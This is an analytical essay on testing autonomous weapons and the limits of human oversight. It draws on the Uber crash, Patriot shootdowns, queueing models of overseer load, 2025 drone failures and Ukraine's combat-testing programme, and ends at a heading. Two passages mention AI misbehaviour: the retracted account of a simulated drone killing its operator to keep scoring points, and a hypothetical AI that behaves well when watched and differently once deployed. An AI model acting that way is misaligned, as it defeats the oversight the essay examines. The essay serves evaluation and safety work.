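On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

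The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise make it brake violently. The safety driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no warning when the delay began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the driver started to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

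She had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and did not look up until 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding, and probably could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

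The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak supervision of its drivers as a contributing one. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that an operator's attention was bound to lapse after so many uneventful trips, so it makes little sense to name the driver as the main cause. The driver was streaming a show, which is more than a lapse, but Green's point is a good objection to the trial's design. She had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's plan relied on her to spend hours alone watching a machine that seldom required intervention.

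### A view of the situation

An overseer who sees only the weapon's display sees targets as the weapon has classified them. The Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado as a missile, and they had little else to go by. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to the Ministry of Defence, they lacked the wider picture of air traffic that would have made them more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. They also lacked the codes for a second kind of identification query, which all coalition aircraft used.

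A second person helps only if they have separate information. According to US Central Command's account, summarised in a news story in the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook an F/A-18 for a missile and told its headquarters, which then made the same mistake.

Overseers in a trial often have more information than operators would have in war. On a range, they may know where the testers parked a dummy bus, so they will look closely at any attack near it. Testers who want a realistic result should hide the layout from the overseers and give them only the displays that soldiers will have. A separate safety officer who knows the layout can watch for real danger.

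### A reason to doubt the machine

The Army's training encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They trained against generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. Yet operational tests had already indicated that Patriot sometimes misclassified what its radar tracked. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for these errors, but Hawley found that nobody had tested the assumption. People who rely on an overseer in a trial make the same assumption unless somebody measures how many of the weapon's errors the overseer catches.

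People also supervise a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. The NTSB found this in research on air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial plants, and concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. In one experiment it cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple computer flight simulation, in half-hour sessions. An automatic system checked for faults, and people had to notice when it missed one. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation performed at a constant level noticed far fewer of its failures than people whose automation alternated between good and bad performance. People detected the failures well when monitoring the automation was their only task.

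A desktop simulation cannot establish how often soldiers would catch a weapon's errors, but it does give planners a reason to limit the overseer's job to watching the weapon and stopping it. Uber did the opposite about five months before the crash, when it replaced its two-person crews with a single driver who also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

Better software and warnings about trust may not be enough. When the Army tested revised Patriot software in about 2006, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft like those of 2003 were still far too frequent. Hawley's team had seen the crews complete their training without reaching the required performance, so nobody could use the test to separate the software's faults from the crews' lack of skill. Crews now learn to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly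 when events departed from the script.

### Time

The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado, while Hawley puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. Even a minute is short for people who have been watching an uneventful screen and must first work out what is going on. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Cummings notes in Technology and Society that people under such pressure tend not to weigh all the relevant information.

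An overseer runs out of time sooner when there are several engagements to judge. Suppose a check takes 8 seconds on average and engagements arrive at random, averaging 6 a minute. The overseer is then busy for an average of 48 seconds a minute, or 80 per cent of the time. Some engagements still have to wait, because they sometimes arrive together and the overseer has to check the earlier ones first.

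In the simplest queue model, a single overseer checks cases in order of arrival, and the length of a check varies randomly, with many short checks and a few long ones. An overseer who averages 8 seconds per check can complete 7.5 a minute. The average time from arrival to decision, in seconds, is 60 divided by 7.5 minus the number of arrivals a minute, or 60 ÷ (7.5 − arrivals). With 6 arrivals a minute, the average is 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40 seconds, of which 32 are spent waiting for the check to begin.

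| Engagements a minute | Share of time the overseer is busy | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 9 seconds |
| 3 | 40% | 13 seconds |
| 6 | 80% | 40 seconds |
| 7 | 93% | 120 seconds |

Increasing the rate from 6 engagements a minute to 7 triples the average delay from 40 seconds to two minutes, and at 7.5 a minute the queue never stops growing. The model overestimates the delay if checks vary less in length than it assumes. If every check took exactly 8 seconds, the average delay at 6 engagements a minute would be 24 seconds. The model underestimates the delay if engagements come in waves, as they would in a drone swarm attack.

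The effect of the delay depends on what the weapon does when the overseer has not responded. If it waits for approval, a real target may escape or hit the unit that the weapon was defending. If it fires unless someone objects within 30 seconds, an overseer who works through every case in order will not reach a decision in time for about 47 per cent of engagements at a rate of 6 a minute, though these might all appear as supervised in a trial log.

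An overseer can shorten the queue by checking less. Cutting the average check from 8 seconds to 5 reduces the average delay from 40 seconds to 10, so overload gives even a conscientious person a strong reason to start trusting the machine. Adding a second overseer to the queue cuts the average delay from 40 seconds to between 9 and 10 without shortening the checks.

### A link, and the authority to use it

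A stop order is useful only if it arrives while the weapon can still be stopped. A Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who did not abort the one that hit the F/A-18. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and doubted that the crew knew for certain what they had shot at. A working abort link doesn't help an operator who doesn't know that the missile should be stopped.

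The overseer's order usually reaches a drone by radio. Testers need to measure how long the order takes to arrive, and to try sending it over a weak, jammed or broken signal. During a trial, the drone should stop attacking if it loses the link, since otherwise it could keep attacking without oversight when an enemy or a hill blocks the signal.

The person with the best view also needs the authority to act on it. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so in Hawley's opinion this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Requiring permission to fire does much less harm in a trial, where nobody is depending on the weapon. But an overseer should be able to stop the weapon without permission, because a programme manager asked to approve the halt would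 have a schedule that suffers from it.

### How overseers hide a weapon's errors

Vigilant overseers protect people during a trial but make the weapon look safer than it is. Suppose the weapon errs in 5 per cent of engagements and the overseers catch 80 per cent of the errors. In 1,000 engagements, the weapon selects 50 wrong targets, the overseers stop 40 of these attacks, and 10 go ahead. The trial therefore records harm in 1 per cent of engagements, although the weapon would do harm in 5 per cent without supervision.

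This could reverse a comparison with soldiers. If soldiers attack the wrong target 2 per cent of the time, the supervised weapon appears to do so half as often as they do, but without supervision it does so two and a half times as often.

Testers can recover the weapon's own error rate by dividing the harm rate by the share of errors that overseers miss, here 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 per cent. To do that they must know the catch rate, because very different weapons can produce the same harm:

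| Weapon's error rate | Share of errors that overseers catch | Harm seen in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% |

The weapon's error rate and the share of errors that overseers catch can also change during a trial without anyone noticing. If developers cut the error rate from 5 to 2 per cent, but the overseers relax and catch only half the errors instead of four in five, the harm stays at 1 per cent and the trial's headline result doesn't show how much the weapon has improved.

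A trial report has to count interventions and errors averted as well as harm. Not every intervention averts an error, because overseers also stop correct attacks. If 10 wrong attacks go ahead and overseers halt 60 others, 40 of which evaluators later find had wrong targets, the report should show 10 wrong attacks, 40 errors averted and 20 needless halts. The weapon might have corrected some of those 40 errors itself a moment later. Testers can check this by replaying the recorded sensor data, although a replay, like a shadow decision, can't show how the attack would really have ended.

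Outside a test range, evaluators may not learn about every wrong attack. If overseers catch 40 errors and miss 10, their catch rate is 80 per cent, but if evaluators find out about only 2 of the 10, it appears to be 40 out of 42, or 95 per cent. The most reliable way to measure the catch rate is to plant wrong target selections in a simulator or an unarmed trial, without warning the overseers, and count how many they stop.

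The number of planted errors matters for the same reason as the number of runs. If overseers catch 32 out of 40, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 91 per cent. If the harm rate is exactly 1 per cent, the weapon's own error rate could then be anywhere from about 3 to 11 per cent. But planting errors too often keeps overseers alert. Those who meet a planted error in every tenth engagement will probably catch a larger share of errors than they would with a weapon that errs once in a thousand. Testers can spread the planted errors over long, dull shifts, but they will then need many more shifts.

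Testers should also report the catch rate separately for each kind of error. Suppose a weapon makes 50 errors, of which 40 are attacks outside the boundary, which are obvious on a map, and 10 are attacks on buses that resemble troop carriers. Overseers who stop 39 of the boundary errors and one of the attacks on buses have caught 80 per cent of all errors but given the bus passengers almost no protection.

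### Designing the overseer's role

Supporters of supervised trials can argue that most of these failures are avoidable because a trial, unlike a war, can slow the pace, limit the number of weapons per person and rotate staff before their attention fades. Uber made similar changes before it resumed testing self-driving cars in December 2018. It put two people in each car again, and the person in the driver's seat had only to watch the road and take over when needed. A camera alerted the crew and a supervisor if that person looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and cut the top test speed from 45 miles an hour to 25. The NTSB said the second operator and the attention monitoring began to address the failures in oversight.

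Someone also has to supervise the overseers. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had cameras facing its drivers but seldom reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, it identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the driver in the crash.

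Having a human overseer should not be a reason to remove other safeguards. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off in autonomous mode because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and both systems might try to control the brakes. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its emergency braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have performed worse. After the crash, Uber's engineers found a way to run both systems together.

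Overseers also need practice handling surprises. After 2003, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises they had not been briefed on. It also recommended giving operators more control. But operators can also interfere too much. Hawley warns that those who distrust the automation may not be able to cope with a large missile attack. A trial should therefore run at a realistic pace and count needless halts, since a halt that only wastes a run on the range could lead to deaths in a defended town.

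Good supervision in a trial may not carry over to combat. An overseer's average decision time rises from 9 seconds at one engagement a minute to 40 seconds at six. If the catch rate also falls from 80 to 50 per cent because the crew is tired and frightened, harm rises from 1 to 2.5 per cent with no change in the weapon. A force can deal with this by approving the weapon only for the staffing and pace used in the trial, for example one operator for every two weapons and no more than three engagements a minute. It can also rehearse at combat pace with simulated targets and ordinary crews, and use the catch rate from those rehearsals.

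For a weapon like the Harpy, which has no supervisor in war, officials should ignore the supervised harm rate and judge the weapon on its own errors. For a weapon that will keep an operator, both figures matter, particularly as American policy exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review. Hawley, after 35 years with Patriot, believes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. A force short of people in a war will be tempted to give each operator more weapons and less training. If it does, the catch rate measured in the trial will no longer apply to its crews.

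## What controlled settings miss

Overseers can stop only the mistakes a weapon makes while they are watching, and many faults never appear on a test range. Whether a trial finds a fault depends largely on what triggers it. A loose bolt or a confusing screen is present in every run, so each run is another chance to notice it. But if a weapon mistakes a beekeeper in a veil for a soldier in protective gear, that fault won't appear in trials without beekeepers.

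| Fault | What sets it off | Will a range trial show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical fault | Use, vibration, wear | Usually, unless it is rare |
| Software crash | Running the program | Usually |
| Lost link | Distance, hills, interference | Usually |
| Poor interface | An ordinary crew under pressure | Yes, if ordinary crews take part |
| Misread scene | A place unlike the range | Seldom |
| Confusion from weather or clutter | Fog, dust, crowded ground | Only in the conditions of the test days |
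| Wrong reaction to civilians | People doing what nobody scripted | Seldom |
| Defeat by an adapting enemy | Someone who studies the weapon | Seldom |
| Clash between autonomous systems | Several systems in one place | Only if the trial includes several |
| Drift | Later software, or a changed war | No, because it comes after the trial |

A thousand more runs on the same range will help with the first four rows and do very little for the rest.

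### The American test failures of 2025

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's control software. Boats rejected their inputs and idled, and crews were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* says more than a dozen stopped. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that engineers fixed the fault before testing resumed, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

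Two more Navy tests had gone wrong by the end of July. In one, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. In the other, off California, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit its side and vaulted over the deck. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), the Reuters investigation carried by Dawn, cites an unnamed person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to software failures and human error. Communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and the external software steering them. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

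These trials mostly worked, in that they exposed faults in peacetime, nobody died, and at least one official body acted. The July trial also put boats from two makers, Saronic and BlackSea, in the same water. Either company could have tested its own boat alone for months without anticipating the collision.

The accidents also show that stopping can be dangerous near other vessels, even though idling is sensible for a lone boat that cannot accept its commands. In May the idle boats became a potential hazard, and in July a moving boat ran into a stationary one. Testers should therefore try a weapon's "safe" state in traffic as well as on empty water.

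Anduril's aircraft also had several failures that year. During a US Army exercise in Germany that began in January, a Ghost X, a small helicopter drone, spun out of control and crash-landed near soldiers. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. In August a mechanical problem damaged the engine of the company's uncrewed fighter before a planned flight, and an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. In November an aircraft over Eglin Air Force Base released an Altius drone, which dived 8,000 feet into the ground, and a second Altius spiralled down in a separate test, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

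Officials and companies have defended such failures as part of testing. After a mishap with General Atomics' Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototype, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said "This is exactly why we test", Breaking Defense reported. Anduril wrote that "we do fail … a lot" and that the publicised failures were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests. That may well be true, but the fraction is hard to interpret because a bench test of a motor and a full flight each count as one test. Reuters could not establish how many Altius test flights had failed, so the two crashes don't provide a failure rate.

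The Altius crashes are a more mixed case than the boats. Anduril had already called the drone battle-ready and sent hundreds to Ukraine, although dropping one from an aircraft is a different test from launching it on the ground. The Air Force demonstration exposed a fault, but the result can hardly have influenced the Pentagon's next Altius purchase, which was announced the same day and was worth up to $50 million, partly for testing and training. In another Altius trial, a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers paused the demonstration to fix it, and the drone flew two days later. The trial succeeded in catching the fault, but one good flight is weak evidence that the repair worked.

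These reported failures were crashes, stalls, a collision and a fire, which anyone nearby could see. None was an attack on a wrong target. A drone that flies perfectly but picks the wrong lorry causes no visible damage on a range where it isn't allowed to shoot, so a long public list of crashes doesn't show how well a company's weapons identify targets.

### Two stories about machines out of control

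The official findings describe the South African gun accident of October 2007 as a mechanical failure in a gun that its crew had set to manual, although Lin, Bekey and Abney cited the accident as a warning about armed robots.

*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007) is the first official account of the accident, which Lekota gave to parliament as defence minister. Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns stood 20 metres apart in a row to fire at targets on the ground. In the gun's electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within preset boundaries. The crews were using manual mode, in which they aim the gun and clamp it in place. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left along the row and fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, killing nine soldiers and injuring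 15. Early newspaper stories, such as the Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), had described a "computerised" gun spraying hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty.

In January 2008 a military board of inquiry concluded that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a pin failure on a similar gun in another country. The board and the police ruled out both software and negligence.

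Richard Young, who headed a defence electronics company, disagreed. Soon after the accident he told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during range trials in the mid-1990s. The team had strung a rope between two steel poles to hold it, and the gun knocked the poles down. He doubted that the 2007 accident was purely mechanical and wanted the inquiry to examine the software. After the findings came out, he argued in Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) that there had been negligence because the end-stops, which physically limit the gun's swing, were apparently missing. Outsiders could not use the full report to settle the matter, because an opposition party was still demanding its release after a later defence minister confirmed it was complete, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*.

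This was a training exercise with guns the army had owned since 1991, not a trial of a new weapon, but it shows how little firing without a malfunction can reveal. Two days earlier, another battery had done the same exercise with eight guns, each firing 500 to 800 rounds without trouble. If ten of the 48 guns already had sheared pins, and those eight were a random selection, there was about an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them had the defect. Firing at least 4,000 rounds did not expose any such defect, but opening the gearboxes would have. If Young remembers correctly, trials had exposed a runaway gun a decade earlier, and the failure was in how people responded. Whatever the cause, the crews were standing where a malfunctioning gun could hit them.

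In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference that a simulated drone had killed its operator, supposedly because it earned points for destroying air-defence sites and the operator kept vetoing its attacks. News outlets around the world repeated the story. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he "misspoke" about a thought experiment, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). He still considered the outcome plausible, but the story is not evidence about any weapon, because no drone, real or simulated, did this.

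Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that even if the simulation had been real, this result would have meant that the test had worked, because a weapon that behaved this way would fail its review and go back to its designers. He fears that if every failure brings calls to cancel a project, developers will learn to hide failures. That danger is real, but it is a poor reason for outsiders to ask fewer questions. A defence ministry can require programmes to report every failure to an independent test office and promise not to punish them for doing so, while still refusing to field a weapon until the repaired version passes its tests.

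### Hidden faults in driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest civilian example of systems whose faults stay hidden until particular circumstances trigger them. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, calls these faults latent failure modes and expects weapons that use AI to have them too, along with poor handling of uncertainty and planning failures. She concludes from the cars' record that finding such faults requires real-world testing, and that testing weapons only in simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights.

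Controlled tests can miss faults like the one in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. A simulator that gives the planning software a correctly labelled pedestrian would never trigger this fault, because it occurs only when the sensor system keeps changing its classification.

Other latent faults would be easy to simulate if anyone thought of them. Wood recounts how six American F-22 fighters lost their navigation, their fuel systems and some of their communications when they reached the international date line in February 2007. A tester could have put a simulated F-22 on that line in minutes. Testers can find faults like this one with little effort by spreading simulated runs over the whole map, calendar and clock, because they don't have to guess the trigger beforehand.

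Car companies find latent faults by driving enormous distances on public roads, which an armed force can't do with a live weapon. Cummings recommends that governments invest in physical test ranges for AI and agree on standard evaluation protocols. A range provides real glare, dust and radio noise, but people have still arranged everything on it. The nearest equivalent to road mileage would probably be to fly the weapon's sensors and software over ordinary towns and farmland on an unarmed aircraft and record which targets the software would have selected. Those records would have the same gaps as other shadow decisions, but the people below would be behaving naturally.

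### New places, weather and clutter

Recognition software usually labels any picture, even one unlike anything in its training. Because it compares patterns, a combine harvester under a tarpaulin may match "tank" better than any other label it has. Fog and dust remove details the software depends on, and clutter hides part of the target or surrounds it with similarly shaped objects.

The usual way of dividing data can hide this weakness. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a white paper critical of these weapons, notes that data scientists commonly split one data set at random into training and test sets. The two sets then share the same coincidences. Testers can get a more useful figure by keeping whole places and seasons out of the training data and testing on those. Suppose a program is right 96 per cent of the time on a random split, but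 84 per cent on a range in a country its developers never visited. Its error rate has quadrupled, from 4 per cent to 16. The test report should give both scores and, separately, the score for the worst place.

Armed forces seldom publish a weapon's scores in both familiar and unfamiliar places, so an official can't rely on a typical drop between the two. Ukraine's forces declined to tell Reuters how Anduril's equipment had performed, citing state secrecy laws. Anduril says that electronic warfare early in the war left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent. That figure describes whole drones under enemy interference, so it doesn't show how far the accuracy of image recognition fell. An official approving a weapon should ask for its own scores in both kinds of place, and treat a missing score for unfamiliar places as a gap in the trial.

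Testers can predict some of these failures if they know what the software responds to. For example, if it recognises tanks mostly by their tracks, testers can predict that tall grass will be a problem without testing it there. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend that testers first establish what drives a system's decisions and then check that explanation against its behaviour.

Testers can't schedule fog, and if none occurs during the trial, the weapon's operating limits should exclude fog. US Army units learned that the Ghost X drone needed better power management in extreme cold by flying it in those conditions. Testers should also count how often a weapon reports low confidence and holds fire in unfamiliar scenes, because a weapon that does this is less dangerous than one that scores slightly higher but always gives an answer.

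### Stand-ins for targets and people

Almost everything a weapon encounters on a test range is a substitute for what it would face in combat. In September 2023, an Altius-700M drone with a live warhead hit a mock-up of an SA-17, a Russian-designed air-defence system, at the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Anduril said the drone was "accurate and effective against the chosen target set" (C4ISRNET, 2024). The claim is rightly limited to those targets. The hit shows that the drone could reach an object of that size and that its warhead worked, but not that it could find a real SA-17 hidden by its crew.

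A learned system identifies targets from patterns in its sensor data, and a dummy tank may not produce the same patterns as a real one. It may have no hot engine, its edges may be too clean, and the lorry that delivered it may have left a trail leading to it. Software trained on real tanks may therefore ignore the dummy, which makes a good weapon look bad. Software trained on pictures from the same range may instead have learned to find dummies or delivery trails, in which case it will do very well in the trial but fail against real tanks.

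Testers can check this directly by running the software on recordings of the dummies and of a few real vehicles, perhaps captured or borrowed ones. If it finds 95 per cent of the dummies but 75 per cent of the real vehicles, it misses real vehicles five times as often, and the range score needs a correction or a warning. Testers can also change one feature at a time, for example by warming the dummy, erasing the trail, or parking a civilian lorry at the end of a similar trail. If the software attacks the lorry, it has been relying on the trail to identify targets.

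The weapon's own side usually builds the decoys used on a test range, and it has less incentive than an enemy to make them convincing. Testers should get their decoys from a team that has no contact with the developers and whose reputation depends on fooling the weapon.

Role-players may be the least realistic stand-ins. They are mostly adults, they know a weapon is present, and they follow scripted routes. Civilians in a war run back for a goat, crowd around a burning vehicle, or drive fast at night without lights because they are frightened. Software that has learned to associate speed, grouping or darkness with fighters may classify them as hostile. Colijn and Podar imagine a surveillance drone that begins to track aid convoys as suspicious. They give no real case, but it is easy to see how this could happen, since a line of aid lorries moves much like a military supply column.

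Planners can test for this by asking people who have lived through a war what they and their neighbours did, and by giving role-players an aim, such as getting a sick relative across the area, without telling them how to achieve it. They can also run an unarmed version of the weapon on recordings of real markets, funerals and evacuations. The trial report should count the different kinds of civilian behaviour the weapon met, so that two hundred role-players walking along a road count as one kind.

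Colijn and Podar also raise the possibility that an AI system might behave well under supervision and differently once deployed. They illustrate this with an invented scenario and offer no evidence from a weapon. A simple image recogniser has no obvious way to plan this, but it can produce much the same result by reacting to features that exist only on the test range. The possibility would be harder to dismiss with more general AI that plans its own actions. In either case, testers should remove signs that a run is a test and check whether the behaviour changes.

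### Enemies and other machines

An enemy who finds a rare fault will trigger it on purpose. A fixed list of enemy tricks can't test for this, because the enemy will look for one that isn't on the list. Porter and colleagues propose measuring how quickly an adversary can find an exploit and how quickly the system's owners can counter it. Suppose a team playing the enemy needs three weeks to find a new weakness after each repair, while developers need eight weeks to repair and retest the weapon. The weapon is then vulnerable to a known trick for eight weeks in every 11, or 73 per cent of the time. Cutting the repair to two weeks reduces this to 40 per cent. The team playing the enemy needs copies of the weapon, freedom to depart from the script, and enough time to learn from its failures, which an ordinary exercise of a few days doesn't allow.

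Emergent behaviour, in which systems that work well alone go wrong together, is hard to test for because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of systems. Five kinds of machine make 10 pairs and 20 kinds make 190, and groups of three or more add to the total. Simulation can cover many of these groups, and live tests can then try the ones that behaved oddly. Someone has to be responsible for the combinations, but each programme office tests its own product, so Porter and colleagues suggest giving the job to a central body. The July boat collision, which involved two makers and outside software, is the sort of accident such a body would look for.

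### Change after the trial

A weapon can become worse after its trial if developers change the software, or if the world changes while the software stays the same.

Updates can make a weapon worse too gradually for testers to notice. Suppose a recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time, and each of ten updates lowers its accuracy by half a percentage point. A check on 1,000 new images can easily be off by a whole point through chance, so testers who compare each version only with the previous one will probably approve all ten. By then accuracy is 90 per cent and the recogniser makes twice as many errors. Testers can avoid this by comparing every version with the one that originally passed, but frequent updates make that harder. Anduril told Reuters that its teams "push software updates in real time" for drones in combat, which may help against new jamming but leaves little time for retesting.

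Porter and colleagues add that over-optimising a system for one task can raise its score on that task but make it harder to change the system or teach it a related task later. They want testers to measure flexibility as well as performance. One way would be to give the developers a modest new requirement during the trial, such as an additional vehicle type, and see how long the change takes and what else it breaks.

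Conditions can also change even if the weapon is never updated. Colijn and Podar give the example of an army that changes its uniforms, so that software trained on the old ones no longer recognises its soldiers. Civilians may buy surplus army lorries, or shelling may turn a familiar street into rubble. The weapon's trial record will not reflect these changes. An approval should therefore have an expiry date, and lapse sooner if the weapon moves to a new region or the enemy changes its equipment. Somebody also has to keep collecting recordings from the places where the weapon is in use, with a reliable account of what was there, so that the next test reflects current conditions.

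## First use in war as a trial

Combat supplies much of what a test range lacks, above all an enemy who adapts. Since July 2025, Ukraine has invited foreign arms companies to try their weapons in its war against Russia. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, promised them experience "that simply cannot be simulated in a lab" (Desmarais, 2025, *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine*). His claim is fair when it comes to jamming and unsuitable hardware, but combat seldom shows how often a weapon attacks people it should have left alone. Officials need to know this before they let a weapon choose targets.

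### Who does what in Ukraine's trials

Brave1, a government-backed defence technology group, runs the "Test in Ukraine" programme, which accepts drones, uncrewed ground vehicles, electronic warfare equipment and AI products. A company supplies the weapon and can send its own team or leave the testing to Brave1, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*. A company that does not send a team trains Ukrainian troops online, then waits for them to use the weapon and report back, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025). The report contains performance data and the soldiers' comments.

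According to Innovation Agency Lithuania's *Testing opportunities in Ukraine*, a guide for Lithuanian companies, Brave1 assesses a company's application, agrees the format and conditions with the company, and arranges a test in "real or near-real conditions". Those conditions vary widely. The first participant, the German manufacturer Diehl, tried its ground vehicle on a brigade's training ground. By May 2026 dozens of companies were testing, some of them at the front, according to UNIAN's *Западные компании выстраиваются в очередь ради испытаний своего оружия в Украине*. OBOZ.UA's *Страна номер один* reports that Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said companies can afterwards describe their products as tested in Ukraine and in some cases as combat-proven. A buyer should ask which description applies and where the product was tested.

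A company can also have its weapon tested outside the programme in two ways. Iron Range, a state service, tests weapons on military ranges by an agreed method and issues an official expert report. The company can instead go directly to a unit, which uses the weapon in real operations and gives its opinion. This second route is the closest to the fighting, but the Lithuanian guide mentions no standard method or official report for it.

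### How much the drones decide

In most of the cases that outsiders can document, a weapon begins to act autonomously only after a person has chosen the target. According to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), a Ukrainian drone lost its link to its operator in November 2025 and steered itself into what was probably a Russian tank. The drone was semi-autonomous because the operator had already selected the target.

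In *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs*, Chomsky relays a ministry statement that a Brave1 member has automated 95 per cent of the work of intercepting an attack drone and has tested the system in combat in the Kharkiv region. The operator still picks the target and orders the attack. The 95 per cent figure is the software's share of the work and doesn't measure how often the software is right.

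UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception, but that the country has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons that use AI. Verification may mean little in practice. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), reporting for Radio Svoboda, quote praise for software that draws a box around a target a kilometre away that the operator may not see. An operator who approves such a box is relying on the software to identify the target.

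Russia has reportedly gone further with a drone called the V2U. Salon reports that Ukrainian analysts found a small computer for AI software in recovered V2Us, and that versions recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment an operator would need. The missing equipment is good evidence that nobody could supervise those drones after launch, but weaker evidence that they chose their own targets, because a drone without a radio could also fly to a spot that somebody picked beforehand. Nobody has a reliable count of drones with AI functions on either side, though they seem to be a small share of the millions of drones in use.

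### What combat reveals

Combat quickly exposes unsuitable equipment. Occam Industries, a British start-up, brought AI software to Ukraine on European-made hardware. The software did well in early tests, but the hardware didn't suit conditions at the front, so Brave1 introduced the company to Ukrainian manufacturers, whose drones now carry the software.

Jamming is one of the main reasons for giving drones autonomy, according to UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, because a drone that can recognise its target doesn't need a working link for the last stretch of its flight. Ukraine also tests drones against jamming on ranges. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* describes one trial in which drones from eight manufacturers flew up to 25 kilometres under several kinds of electronic warfare. But the testers control the jammers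 on a range, while in combat Russian crews can change their methods as soon as a drone starts getting through.

Results from the front also go out of date quickly. Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, Oleksii Vyskub, says that Ukrainian drones often get an update every three months, according to UNIAN. A company that spends a year improving its weapon after a trial may return with one designed to counter the jamming used a year earlier.

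*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that repeatedly tuning a weapon to one setting can make it perform worse in places where nobody has tried it, even places that were in its training data. Its example is a weapon validated only in temperate Europe that does badly in the tropics. A drone that developers have retuned every few months for Ukrainian fields seems likely to have this problem. For buyers elsewhere, "combat-proven in Ukraine" is therefore weak evidence of how a weapon would perform in a desert or a crowded Asian city.

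### Why combat is poor evidence about wrongful harm

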